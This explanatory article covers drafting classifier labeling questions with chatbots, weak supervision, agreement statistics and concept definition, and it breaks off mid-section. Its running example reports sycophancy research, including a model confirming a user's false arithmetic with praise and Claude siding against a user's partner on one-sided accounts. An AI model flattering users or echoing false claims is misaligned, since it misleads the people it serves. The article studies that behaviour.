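# Using a chatbot to draft labeling questions for a classifier, and how its assumptions enter the labels

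## From a concept to a trained classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts items into a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, sends each incoming message to either the inbox or the junk folder. Builders now usually train classifiers rather than write the sorting rules by hand. They collect examples, label each one with the right category, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. The program can then sort items nobody has labeled. Because training relies mostly on the labels, a consistent error in them ends up in the classifier too.

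Some concepts are easy to label because people already agree on what they cover. For others, such as hostility, political slant, or flattery, someone must first write labeling questions, which a person or program can answer for every example by choosing from a fixed set of answers. People building classifiers now often ask a general-purpose chatbot to draft these questions, and within seconds it returns questions that look usable. The draft also determines what counts as an instance of the concept, what doesn't, and how to record the answer. An inherited assumption is a choice of this kind that shapes the labels without anyone having decided on it.

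### One question, followed through

Suppose a company wants to find the replies in which its chat assistant flatters the user. Flattery is the intended concept, which is what the builders want to detect. They then proceed as follows.

1. The company asks a chatbot, here the drafting model, for a labeling question. The chatbot returns "Does the reply contain excessive praise? Yes/No".
2. Somebody answers that question for, say, 10,000 stored replies. This can be a team of people or a language model (the answering model), which may or may not be the model that drafted the question.
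3. A rule turns answers into labels: "yes" becomes "flattering" and "no" becomes "not flattering". The allowed answers and this rule together make up the answer format.
4. The company trains a small, cheap classifier on the replies and their labels, and runs it on new replies as they come in.

From step 2 onward, everyone is working on excessive praise instead of flattery. Whether that matters depends on how far the two overlap. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) give some idea in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, which measures sycophancy, the research term for a model's habit of flattering and validating users when it should inform them. They started with 30 candidate statements about a chatbot's behavior, which ChatGPT helped to draft and reword, and had 877 people rate conversations across three studies. They kept eight statements, in three groups called uncritical agreement,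 obsequiousness and excitement. The obsequiousness group includes "Showed excessive flattery", and scores for that group correlated with scores for uncritical agreement at 0.61 in one study and 0.49 in the next. So a question about praise would pick up some of the uncritical agreement but miss a good deal of it.

The most serious omission is agreement with something false. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophantic agreement as echoing a user's false claim when the model can demonstrably give the right answer. In its example, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and confirms the 5. Without the compliment, the reply would still be sycophantic, but the correct answer to the company's question would be "no". Vennemeyer and colleagues also found separate directions in the models' internal activity for sycophantic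 agreement and for praise, and could strengthen either behavior with little effect on the other. Most of this work used short arithmetic and factual prompts, though the separation held on harder conversational tests. If it holds generally, a company that trained its assistant against the praise classifier could remove the compliments without reducing the false agreement.

"Excessive" has no definition either. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, uses the term "definitional opacity" for when a labeler receives only the name of a concept and fills in whatever it already associates with that name. Human labelers do this too, but a team of them will at least argue about the meaning. Vennemeyer and colleagues dealt with the problem by stating a definition, though a debatable one, that counts all exaggerated praise of the user, deserved or not.

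Finally, the answer format has no place for unclear cases. A labeler who can't tell whether the praise is excessive has to pick "yes" or "no", and the guess then enters the training data looking exactly as certain as every other label. (Language models may also lean toward one of the two answers, which makes the guesses lopsided.)

For comparison, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a working classifier for the same behavior, applied to conversations with the company's own chatbot. It assesses whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to the merit of the user's ideas, and spoke frankly. Only one of the four criteria concerns praise, and it at least specifies that praise is excessive relative to the merit of the ideas. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations seeking personal guidance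 and in 25% of those about relationships. One common pattern in the relationship conversations was Claude agreeing outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. Such a reply may contain no praise. Anthropic's figures have their own weakness, since an automated grader produced them and staff checked only a small subset by hand.

### Three uses of a drafted question

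The company could use its question in different ways, and a bad question does different damage in each.

Human labelers can answer the labeling question, and their answers become the training labels. They sometimes notice that a question fits the examples badly, and may say so.

A developer can put the question to an answering model and train a classifier on the answers. This is far cheaper, and the finished classifier runs without the answering model. In both uses the question defines the target, so the classifier learns to ignore whatever the question omits.

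Another option is to keep the answers as input features, which are facts about each item that the classifier weighs. Muric, Delay and Minton (2024) do this in *Interpretable Cross-Examination Technique (ICE-T)*. To decide whether a patient speaks English, they ask a language model narrower questions, such as whether the medical records mention an interpreter. They convert "yes" to 1, "no" to 0 and "unknown" to 0.5, then train a conventional classifier on these numbers. The labels come from a separate source, so a poor set of questions does less harm. The classifier can learn to give a useless question little weight, and a missing question lowers accuracy without redefining the concept. However, someone must ask a language model the same questions about every new item the classifier handles.

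Some pipelines use language models both to draft the questions and to answer them. In *Deep Natural Language Feature Learning for Interpretable Prediction* (2023), a language model drafts yes/no questions, people merge similar ones, and a language model answers them for a set of examples. A smaller model then trains on those answers, and its outputs become the features of the final classifier.

### Prompted weak supervision

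*Language Models in the Loop* (Smith, Fries and colleagues, 2022) introduced prompted weak supervision, a formal version of using an answering model to produce training labels. It builds on weak supervision, in which experts write many small, unreliable labeling rules in code and a statistical procedure reconciles them. Smith and colleagues replaced the code with questions to a language model. For detecting spam in video comments, the questions included whether a comment asks the reader to do something and whether it refers to the commenter's own channel.

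*Leveraging Large Language Models for Structure Learning in Prompted Weak Supervision* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives a compact notation. There are m questions, h₁ to hₘ, and n unlabeled examples, x₁ to xₙ. The answering model A takes a question and an example and returns text, A(h, x). A label map M turns that text into a vote for one label or an abstention, written ∅. Asking the model every question about every example produces a table of votes with n rows and m columns. A label model then combines the votes in each row into a probability for each label, and the final classifier (the end model) trains on those probabilities.

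Abstention matters because "no" isn't always evidence for the negative label. In the spam task, "yes, the comment asks the reader to do something" is a vote for spam, but "no" is an abstention, because plenty of spam asks for nothing. The invented flattery question uses a cruder rule, where "no" means "not flattering". If "no" had mapped to ∅ instead, another question could still have caught the reply about 18 − 12. When "no" is an abstention, votes for the negative label have to come from other questions. For example, in a task about finding married couples, Smith and colleagues asked whether two people were family members and counted "yes" as a vote against marriage.

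How can a label model judge the questions when nobody has labeled anything? It uses their agreement with each other. Suppose three questions each vote on every example, their errors are independent, and each errs equally often on both labels. For questions i and j, let c be their rate of agreement, doubled, minus 1. Let a be a question's accuracy, doubled, minus 1. Then cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ, and with three questions one can solve for each accuracy:

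a₁ = √(c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃)

If each question is right 80% of the time, any two agree on 68% of examples (0.64 both right, 0.04 both wrong). Every c is then 0.36, every a is 0.6, and the formula recovers the 80%. Smith and colleagues used FlyingSquid, a label model that works from triplets in this way.

The calculation fails when questions share errors. If all three questions are still 80% accurate, but the first two are near-paraphrases that agree on 90% of examples, c₁₂ is 0.8. The formula then overestimates the accuracy of the paraphrases, at about 95%, and underestimates that of the independent question, at about 70%. Su and colleagues warn that answers from a single language model can be strongly correlated. They drop questions that the model represents as near-duplicates and specify in the label model which of the remaining questions depend on each other. This raised scores by 5.9 points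 on average over three tasks, with most of the gain on the task about married couples (from 52.1 to 64.8). No method of combining votes can fill a gap that all the questions share, such as a failure to ask about agreement with false claims.

The 2022 results were strong for one model, T0++, an open model of the time. A classifier trained on its answers to the single question "Is the following comment spam?" reached 58.7% accuracy on the video comments. With ten narrower questions it reached 92.0%, close to the 94.9% from the original code rules. Three early GPT-3 models also improved on that task, but on the two other tasks their scores fell in four of six comparisons. These models are long obsolete, so the numbers should carry little weight today, but the design is still in use. *SALUS* (2026) applies weak supervision to finding wrong answers in benchmarks for database queries, where having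 experts check each answer would cost too much. The 2022 experiment supports splitting a concept into several questions, but it didn't test whether a chatbot should draft them, because people wrote the questions by translating existing code rules.

### Scoring the labels

Papers in this literature often use two kinds of score. One measures how closely labels match a reference set assumed to be correct, usually an expert's. The other measures how much labelers agree with one another, without assuming that any of them is correct.

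Suppose two labelers answer the flattery question for the same 100 replies.

| | Second labeler: yes | Second labeler: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeler: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First labeler: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

If the second labeler is an expert whose answers serve as reference labels, the first labeler's precision is the share of their "yes" answers that are right, which is 20 out of 30, or 0.67. Their recall is the share of true cases they found, which is 20 out of 25, or 0.80. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here. F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low.

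Similar F1 scores can hide a real difference between classifiers. Smith and colleagues report that one of the spam rules, which looks for the phrase "check out", has 100% precision and 45% recall when written as code. When put as a question to T0++, it has 76% precision and 58% recall, because the model also accepts phrases with a similar meaning. The F1 scores work out to 0.62 and 0.66, but someone who wants to delete comments automatically would still much prefer the code for its precision.

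Now suppose neither labeler is an expert. They agree on 85 of the 100 replies, an observed agreement of 0.85. Some of that would happen by chance. The first labeler says "yes" 30% of the time and the second 25%, so two people answering at random at those rates would both say "yes" on 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 of replies and both say "no" on 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525. Expected agreement is therefore 0.60. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the labelers achieved:

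κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea but uses disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. As *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains, alpha can handle more than two labelers, missing answers, and scales as well as categories, which makes it convenient for mixed groups of people and models. For the 100 replies in the table above, alpha is 0.626, practically the same as kappa. One widely used convention calls a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", while a common convention for alpha is to discard data below 0.667, so these replies meet the first cut-off but not the second.

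The correction for chance has the most effect when a category is rare. When nearly every text is a "no", raw agreement is close to 100% almost regardless of how well people label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 published labeling studies, including one on negative campaigning in which human coders agreed on 98.7% of pairs but alpha was 0.869. Across the 14 studies, models agreed less with people on tasks where people agreed less with each other. In the half with higher human agreement, alpha among humans averaged 0.61, and all but one of the models scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with the humans. In the other half, alpha among humans averaged 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. A low score may therefore reflect the concept or the wording of the question more than the labeler.

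### Reliability and validity

Agreement scores measure reliability, which is how consistently the same questions, asked again in the same way, produce the same labels. Validity is how well the labels capture the intended concept. Two careful labelers could agree on every reply in the flattery example, giving a kappa of 1, and still both miss the one about 18 − 12.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, compared a language model's ratings of 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI with survey answers from the same respondents. The model rated each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explainability. Five runs agreed almost perfectly, with intraclass correlations (an agreement measure for numerical ratings) above 0.99. But the ratings' correlations with the survey answers were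 only 0.029 for safety, 0.176 for rights and 0.097 for explainability. The model may still have read the texts correctly, since a lobby group may write one thing in public and answer differently in a survey, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina themselves treat the two as different expressions of a concern. Even so, the ratings would have been a very poor substitute for the survey answers, and checking the agreement between runs would not have revealed this.

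Agreement between models and people doesn't guarantee accurate labels either. Pita cites a study in which ChatGPT and human raters scored speed-dating transcripts for romantic attraction, and the scores were compared with whether each pair exchanged contact details. ChatGPT's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated with the outcome at only about 0.12. Both ChatGPT and the raters treated negative wording as a sign of rejection, although it weakly predicted attraction in these conversations.

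Testing validity requires something outside the labels to compare them with. Rehani and colleagues used conversations with chatbots instructed either to flatter or to challenge the user. For reliability, they checked whether scores on the eight statements rise and fall together, and found an internal consistency of 0.86 and 0.83 in two samples (this statistic is also written "alpha", but it differs from Krippendorff's). For validity, they checked whether the flattering bots scored higher, and found that they did, by 2.3 standard deviations in the first sample. Three language models given the same eight statements separated the two sets of bots even more sharply, over 838 conversations. However, flattery is easy to detect in bots instructed to flatter, so the result doesn't show how well the models would rate the milder flattery of an ordinary assistant. Each model also rated each conversation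 only once, so it is unclear how stable the ratings are.

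## The case for letting the model draft the questions

A chatbot's first labeling question can be poor, as the question about excessive praise was. People who favor model drafting accept this, but they would ask the chatbot for many questions, test them on examples, and keep the ones that work.

Drafting questions with a chatbot takes little effort, and it probably produces a wider range of questions than one person would. Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, obtained 674 yes/no questions from GPT-4 with six prompts. Muric and colleagues argue that non-experts have little chance of writing a good set. They add that hand-written rules for combining the answers soon become unmanageable, because few examples meet every criterion and the possible combinations multiply.

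Supporters also like that people can read the questions. Most text classifiers work on long lists of numbers that people can't interpret. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) instead sort credit applicants by ten written criteria. A lender can then explain that an applicant was classed as at risk because of high revolving debt and a debt more than 60 days overdue. A credit officer can check both against the credit report.

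Finally, supporters argue that a bad question needn't do much harm if the classifier can discount it. The drafting model then only has to produce some good questions among many, which is much easier than one perfect question.

### One main question and four helpers

The technique from Muric and colleagues, ICE-T, is the simplest version.

1. A person writes the main question, such as "Does the patient speak English, according to their medical records?"
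2. The drafting model (GPT-4) receives the main question and a request for four yes/no questions that would help to answer it. Muric and colleagues used whatever came back, without selecting or editing.
3. The answering model answers all five questions about each document. Turned into numbers, the answers for one document might be (1, 0.5, 0, 1, 1), where 0.5 means "unknown".
4. A classifier trains on these lists and on existing labels.

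Besides the question about an interpreter, the drafted helpers for this task asked whether the record gives a language preference, lists English as the primary language, or notes earlier consultations in English. A medical record is unlikely to state outright that a patient speaks English. When GPT-4 had to answer the main question alone, it was right for only 23% of patients. With the helpers and the trained classifier, accuracy was 97%. Across 17 tasks in medicine, law, climate and politics, average accuracy rose from 70% to 89% with GPT-4 as the answering model, and from 68% to 85% with GPT-3.5. (The paper reports a score called micro F1, which equals accuracy when every item gets one of two labels.)

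These averages overstate what the drafted questions contributed. The classifier had at least 202 labeled examples on every task, while the model answering alone had none. A classifier learns several things from labels that are unrelated to the questions, most importantly how common each answer is.

The detailed results show that this happened. When the task was to find unfair sentences in online terms of service, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 33.5% to 88.7%, one of the largest gains in the study. But macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the two categories so that the rare one counts equally, was only 0.470. A classifier that put every sentence in the common category would get exactly these numbers. It would be right 88.7% of the time, with an F1 of 2 × 0.887 / 1.887 = 0.940 for the common category and 0 for the rare one, which averages to 0.470. The same arithmetic fits six of the 17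 tasks with GPT-3.5, though only one with GPT-4, so the drafted questions apparently contributed nothing to the classification on those tasks.

A second experiment gives a fairer estimate of what the extra questions add, because labels were available throughout. Muric and colleagues had the model draft nine helper questions for each task, then trained the same type of classifier on random selections from the ten questions, with GPT-3.5 answering. The average score was 0.76 with one question. Adding three raised it to 0.80, and further questions brought it to 0.82, a total gain of six points. They also mention earlier small trials in which questions written by experts generally did better. The published experiments used only questions drafted by the model, partly to show what is possible without an expert.

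Some of the drafted questions are clearly weak. The task on alcohol abuse refers to "weekly recommended limits", and one question sets the limit at 14 units, a number nobody on the project chose. A question for the terms-of-service task asks whether the consumer had an opportunity to negotiate the contract, which a single sentence from the contract can hardly show.

### Drafting hundreds and keeping a few

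Benara and colleagues relied much more on selection. They wanted to predict brain activity from language, using brain scans of three people who each listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. Their six prompts asked GPT-4, among other things, to draw on its knowledge of neuroscience, to brainstorm properties of narrative sentences, and to work from examples of the text. The answers to all 674 questions turned each short passage into a list of ones and zeros, which served as its embedding (a set of numbers that represents a text).

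They then fitted an elastic net, a type of regression that penalizes large weights and pushes the weights of redundant or uninformative questions to zero. One setting left 29 questions, including "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" For one listener, predictions based on those 29 correlated with the measured brain responses at 0.122, compared with 0.118 for an established set of 985 features that specialists had developed for this purpose. Both correlations are low, but the 29 questions did at least as well as the specialists' features. This is probably the best single result for model drafting in the early work. It also depended on brain recordings, an outcome that no language model had produced.

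Benara and colleagues also tried selection without any such outcome. They had GPT-4 draft 25 questions for each of four text collections, pooled the 100 questions, and asked GPT-4 to pick the ones relevant to each collection. This doubled a score for how well the answers separated the categories, from 0.095 to 0.191. GPT-4 picked about 26 questions per collection on average, roughly as many as it had drafted for each, so it may mostly have picked the questions it had drafted for that collection.

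Sun, Huang and colleagues criticize this style of drafting in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024). They quote an earlier prompt that asks for "100 specific, non-overlapping yes/no questions" about example sentences. They think the resulting questions are often too generic, and that many get a "yes" for a large share of texts. Their alternative, contrastive question generation, shows the drafting model what the questions should exclude.

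Sun and colleagues first sorted 6.8 million texts into 5,000 clusters by similarity. For each cluster, they gave the drafting model six texts from inside it, 18 from neighboring clusters and 18 from elsewhere. The model had to write ten questions with the answer "yes" for all six and "no" for the other 36. The researchers illustrate the idea with whales and dolphins, which the questions must separate from sharks and rays, giraffes and deer, and eagles and hawks. "Does it live in water?" also gets a "yes" for sharks, and "Is it a mammal?" also gets a "yes" for giraffes. A question about echolocation separates whales and dolphins from all the other animals.

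In early experiments, the drafting model often satisfied the instruction by joining two conditions with "and". For the animals, it might ask "Is it a mammal and does it live in water?" Such a question can fit the examples perfectly without identifying anything deeper they share, and a "no" doesn't show which condition failed. Sun and colleagues therefore told the model to keep questions concise and to avoid "and" and "or" unless necessary.

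They filtered the drafts with a simple score:

quality = share of "yes" answers inside the cluster − share of "yes" answers outside it

The answering model applied each question to five texts from its own cluster and five from other clusters. If it answered "yes" for four of the first five and one of the second five, the question scored 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Up to four questions per cluster were kept, and 9,614 remained after near-duplicates were removed. On seven standard tests of whether texts that people consider similar get similar embeddings, the contrastive questions averaged 77.6, compared with 65.2 for questions drafted in the earlier style.

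This filter worked without human labels because its aim was to describe texts in general, so any question that separated one cluster from another was useful. But detecting flattery requires questions that separate flattery from everything else, and there is no reason to expect clusters of similar texts to follow that boundary.

With thousands of questions, the main expense is answering them rather than drafting them. Sun and colleagues estimated that asking GPT-4o mini 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million articles would cost about $245,000. They instead trained a small model to imitate GPT-4o mini's answers, which cut the cost to $41. The small model matched 96% of the answers on texts it hadn't seen. However, in about a quarter of the cases where it answered "yes", GPT-4o mini had answered "no".

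### Checklist toolkits and feedback loops

The models in these 2024 experiments are obsolete, but work on the methods has continued. By March 2026, developers could install drafting as a standard component. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) combines ten published procedures in one software library, mainly for judging language models' replies. It sorts the procedures by what the drafting model works from.

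| Type | Starting material |
|---|---|
| Direct | The task itself, sometimes with a reference answer |
| Contrastive | Better and worse replies to the same task |
| Inductive | Comments from reviewers or users |
| Deductive | Dimensions of quality that experts have defined |
| Interactive | Records of people and models thinking aloud as they judge |

Direct and contrastive drafting produce a new checklist for every task, so the questions used to judge a reply vary by task. The other types start from more human input and produce one list for a whole collection, which is closer to what someone training a classifier needs. The library can then merge duplicate questions, remove those that are too specific, and test whether a language model can apply each one.

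To validate the library, Zhou and Tan used 100 pairs of replies in which one was known to be better. GPT-5 mini drafted the checklists and GPT-5 answered them. With direct drafting, the better reply scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. Contrastive drafting did slightly worse, with the better reply scoring higher in 70 pairs, lower in 16 and the same in 14. Both methods are useful for comparing systems over many replies, but even direct drafting failed to identify the better reply in a quarter of the pairs.

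Results were weaker in a new domain, authors' rebuttals to peer reviews of their papers. Across four types of drafting, checklist scores correlated with the reviewers' ratings at only 0.19 to 0.27. This may be partly because reviewers mostly rate the paper, and a good rebuttal can't make up for a bad paper. Zhou and Tan caution against replacing human judgment with checklist scores in high-stakes settings without careful validation.

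The other development was repeated drafting with feedback. In October 2026 Butler and colleagues described a loop that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, both to draft the questions and to answer them. The loop starts with ten yes/no features (criteria that are either present or absent in an example). The model checks labeled examples for each feature, and a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one visible weight per feature and category, trains on the answers. The model then receives a report on the examples the classifier got wrong, how often each feature is present in each category, and how much accuracy drops without that feature. It keeps the most important features and replaces the weak ones. If the new set does better in cross-validation (repeated training on part of the data and testing on the rest), the next round starts from it.

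The table compares the first draft with the set after 15 rounds, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 choosing the category directly.

| Task | First draft | After feedback | Model answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (4 categories) | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotions in online comments (7 categories) | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk (2 categories) | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

Feedback helped on two tasks and slightly hurt on the third, where the category names are already self-explanatory. The gains are uncertain because each test split held only about 100 examples. The improvement on credit risk is about four applicants, and the first draft's score on that task varied by almost six points between splits. The comparison with direct answering is more convincing. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad risks, the model called 81% of applicants bad risks when it answered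 directly. Written features and a trained classifier largely removed that imbalance.

The final features also show what the loop rewards. Three of the ten credit features join conditions with "and", the habit that Sun and colleagues had suppressed. That may be justified here, because opening three accounts in a year probably means more for someone with a short credit history. The emotion features are more worrying. The prompt forbade features that require subjective judgment, and the resulting features were mostly word lists. One checks for "works, good, great, nice, love", and another for phrases such as "didn't know" and "what is". These words may predict which emotion a labeler chose, but a person asked to define joy or surprise wouldn't list them.

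### Codebooks drafted from published papers

In the studies so far, data did the filtering. People can also check the drafts against a written source. The researchers behind *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* needed codebooks for the 14 political science studies they repeated, and most of the original ones were unpublished. They read each article in full, uploaded it to GPT-5.5 through ChatGPT, and asked for:

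- a definition of the category in no more than ten words, based on the article's own use of the concept where possible
- one rule each for "yes", "no" and borderline cases, also limited to ten words
- five keywords or related expressions
- a summary of the article in up to three sentences, and of its texts in up to two.

The researchers compared every component with the article and corrected whatever was inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent with the original usage. They also added the same role description and instruction to reason step by step to each codebook. The results therefore apply to drafts that people had checked, and are little evidence of how well GPT-5.5 would have done alone.

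Three researchers then labeled 100 texts per study without discussing them. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was highest for negative campaigning and lowest for emotive rhetoric, at −0.022, slightly worse than chance. Alpha was below 0.4 in seven of the 14 studies. Rare categories account for some of the low scores, and the researchers had deliberately skipped the training that labelers normally get. The very short definitions probably contributed. Emotive rhetoric was defined as "Language eliciting emotional response beyond literal policy content", which leaves each labeler to decide how much emotion is enough.

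One follow-up supports this explanation. In a study of advice given to American leaders during Cold War crises, researchers and models judged whether a text dealt mainly with an adversary's politics or with military matters. One of the researchers wrote a longer codebook for this question, with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64. They had seen the same texts before, which may have helped, but most of the recent models also agreed more closely with the humans, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two older, small models did worse with the longer instructions. The improvement didn't necessarily come from having a human write the codebook, since the prompt had limited GPT-5.5 to ten words per rule and it might have written a good long codebook if asked.

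To check whether their findings depended on the reconstructed codebooks, the researchers also had people and models label 100 texts from each of three other studies with original, expert-developed codebooks. The table gives agreement as alpha.

| Study | Among the original labelers | Among the three researchers | GPT-5.5 with the original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy areas in British party manifestos | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
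| Nostalgia in European party manifestos | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Types of political violence in Pakistan | one label per text | not given here | 0.64 |

On the Pakistani data, the researchers' agreement with the original labels averaged only 0.46. A current model can evidently apply an expert's codebook about as consistently as a careful person can. But this is evidence about how well models answer questions, not how well they draft them. Nobody tested the drafted codebooks by labeling the same texts with a draft and with the expert version.

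The closest substitute comes from three of the 14 studies, for which the original human labels were available. Researchers working from the drafted and corrected codebooks disagreed with those labels no more than they disagreed with one another. This is encouraging for the study of negative campaigning, where they almost always agreed with one another, but less so for the studies of gun regulation and Cold War advice, where their agreement under the drafted codebooks was low (alphas of 0.41 and 0.27).

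A draft can also be checked against its source only if the source has a settled definition of the category. Under the drafted codebook for "taxes", for example, any mention of taxes, fees, prices or cost increases is a "yes", so a complaint about rising prices would count. The article explains this broad rule, which would otherwise look like a mistake, because the original category came from a statistical grouping of survey answers around the words "increase", "tax" and "cost". A company drafting questions about flattery has no article to consult, so it could not check in this way whether a similarly broad rule was right.

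### Where selection by data falls short

The argument for drafting many questions and discarding the bad ones depends on having something reliable to test them against. ICE-T had medical records that people had already labeled, the brain study had scans, and the credit task had known categories for each applicant. But many people draft labeling questions because they have no labels and need the questions to produce them, so they can't select questions by how well they predict the correct labels.

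It is better to have experts label a few hundred examples and use those labels to select questions than to use a chatbot's own labels. The chatbot's labels would favor questions that reproduce its idea of the concept, including any mistakes in it. Using expert labels keeps most of the savings, but the experts must first agree on what they are looking for, which is the work that drafting was meant to avoid.

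A second limitation is that selection is limited to questions already drafted. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* that a pool without the important concepts can produce an inaccurate classifier and mislead people about which concepts matter. Their example is predicting whether a patient will return to the hospital. Even "smoking status" has endless variants, such as whether the patient has quit or uses other substances, so no list drafted in advance will contain them all.

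Their remedy is to keep drafting while the classifier trains. The procedure starts with a handful of questions and repeatedly tries to replace one of them. It splits the labeled examples at random, shows the drafting model key phrases from one part, and asks for a new question. The other part decides whether to accept it:

probability of accepting = min(1, L_new / L_old)

L is the probability that a classifier assigns to the held-back labels when it uses a given set of questions. If the new question makes those labels more probable, the procedure always accepts it. If it makes them half as probable, the procedure accepts it half the time, so that the search doesn't get stuck on the first decent set. Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions and with enough data, the search settles on the best set of concepts even if the drafting model's suggestions are unreliable.

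Searching for the best set of questions is a good way to address missing questions, and a better one than drafting a longer list, but it still requires trusted labels. In the proof, the "best" set is the one that best predicts the labels, so if the labels omit false agreement, the search will converge on questions that omit it too.

A question can also predict the labels well without capturing the concept. The echolocation question separates whales and dolphins from every other animal in the example. Sun and colleagues note that, applied more widely, it would also include bats. It would exclude blue whales, which don't echolocate. Including bats is a bonus for an embedding, because the question describes something real about them, but it is an error for a whale detector, and no test on the original eight animals could have revealed it.

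Selection can also throw out a good question because the answering model handles it badly. Benara and colleagues tested several models on 54 yes/no tasks, and the worst result was for "Is the input about math research?" The question is clear enough, but the negative examples came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered "yes" to most of them because they contained numbers and notation. Accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A filter based only on final accuracy would drop this question, when it would be better to define "math research" more precisely or use a better answering model. Butler and colleagues therefore recommend checking the accuracy of the individual answers separately from the accuracy of the final classifier.

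## The case for having people define the concept first

Some researchers think people should define the concept before any labeling questions are drafted, because trustworthy labels depend on a settled concept. *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025) makes the fullest argument for this. It argues that language models tempt researchers to skip the definition, and that neither a more accurate model nor a later statistical correction removes the resulting error.

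They mainly criticize researchers who give a model the name of a concept and ask for a "yes" or "no". Asking a chatbot to draft the labeling question may be even more tempting, because the draft looks as if someone has already thought about the definition.

### One word, four definitions

Halterman and Keith distinguish three levels of definition. The loosest is only a name, as in "Is this a protest?" A dictionary definition gives the usual meaning of the word. A stipulative definition sets a word's meaning for one project, with rules for what to include and exclude. They argue that most social science needs stipulative definitions, because researchers use the same word for different things.

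To show this, they compared four established codebooks. ACLED is a dataset on political violence and protest, and the Crowd Counting Consortium (CCC) records crowds in the United States. CAMEO is a scheme for coding political events, and ACE was a program for extracting information from text.

| | ACE | ACLED | CAMEO | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | "a large number" | three people | none implied | none |
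| Violence by protesters | included | excluded | included, as a subtype | included |
| Labor strikes | included | excluded | included, as a subtype | not recorded |
| Online protests | probably excluded | excluded | not mentioned | included |

A crowd that smashes shop windows can therefore be a protest in three of these codebooks but not in ACLED. None of the four is more correct than the others. A researcher who thinks peaceful crowds encourage others to oppose the government should exclude violent ones, while someone studying the cost of policing might want to include them.

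Before language models, researchers had to make these choices because the labelers they hired would ask whether strikes count as protests, or how many people must be present. A model given only the word "protest" returns plausible labels without researchers having to answer such questions. Halterman and Keith call this silent failure. One of their examples is their own 2021 study, in which they asked a model whether police had failed to intervene in communal violence in India, but never defined "intervene".

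They offer two standards for a complete definition. It should cover every aspect that experts in the field consider relevant, and two experts who apply the written definition independently should agree almost perfectly. Agreement is easy to test, but it only measures reliability. Someone still has to judge whether the definition covers enough, and a company with its own idea of flattery may have no community of experts to ask.

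### Why better models and corrections don't help

Halterman and Keith divide labeling errors into conceptualization errors, which come from gaps in the definition, and operationalization errors, which come from misapplying it. A better answering model makes fewer operationalization errors, and statistical corrections address only that kind.

The correction they recommend is prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023. The model labels everything, people label a random sample, and the difference between them on the sample serves to adjust the model's overall result:

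corrected rate = model's rate on all items + (people's rate on the sample − model's rate on the sample)

Suppose that 20% of the company's 10,000 replies are really flattering. The answering model, working from the drafted question, labels 15% of them as flattering. People answer the same question for 500 randomly chosen replies and say "yes" to 60, or 12%, because the question omits agreement with false claims. The model said "yes" to 75 of the same 500, or 15%. The corrected rate is:

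15 + (12 − 15) = 12%

The correction removes the answering model's error but leaves the question's error of 8 points. In this example it makes the estimate worse, because the model's extra "yes" answers had partly offset the cases the question missed.

The margin of error does not show that the estimate is wrong. For a 95% confidence interval it is 1.96 × √(v₁/N + v₂/n), where N is the total number of items, n is the sample size, v₁ is the variance of the model's labels and v₂ is the variance of the differences between model and people. If the model wrongly said "yes" to 20 of the 500 replies and wrongly said "no" to five, the result is 12%, plus or minus 2.1 points. If the model always agreed with the people, the margin would narrow to 0.6 points, and the company would be more confident in an estimate that is just as wrong.

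It helps to have people label the sample by a definition that includes false agreement. They then find a rate of 20%, and the corrected rate is 15 + (20 − 15) = 20%. The average is right even though the answering model still uses the narrow question. But a classifier trains on individual labels, and the correction doesn't change any of them. The reply about 18 − 12 would still be labeled as not flattering in the training data.

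Halterman and Keith tested the argument in a simulation of how protests affect the vote against a government. Each of the 250 runs used 10,000 invented documents. A peaceful protest raised the outcome by 1, and a violent event lowered it by 5. The simulation compared a complete codebook, which excluded violence from the definition of a protest, with an incomplete one that didn't address violence. Simulated experts labeled 1,000 documents exactly as their codebook required, and a simulated model labeled all 10,000 with varying amounts of random error. A correction method similar to the one above then combined the two sets of labels.

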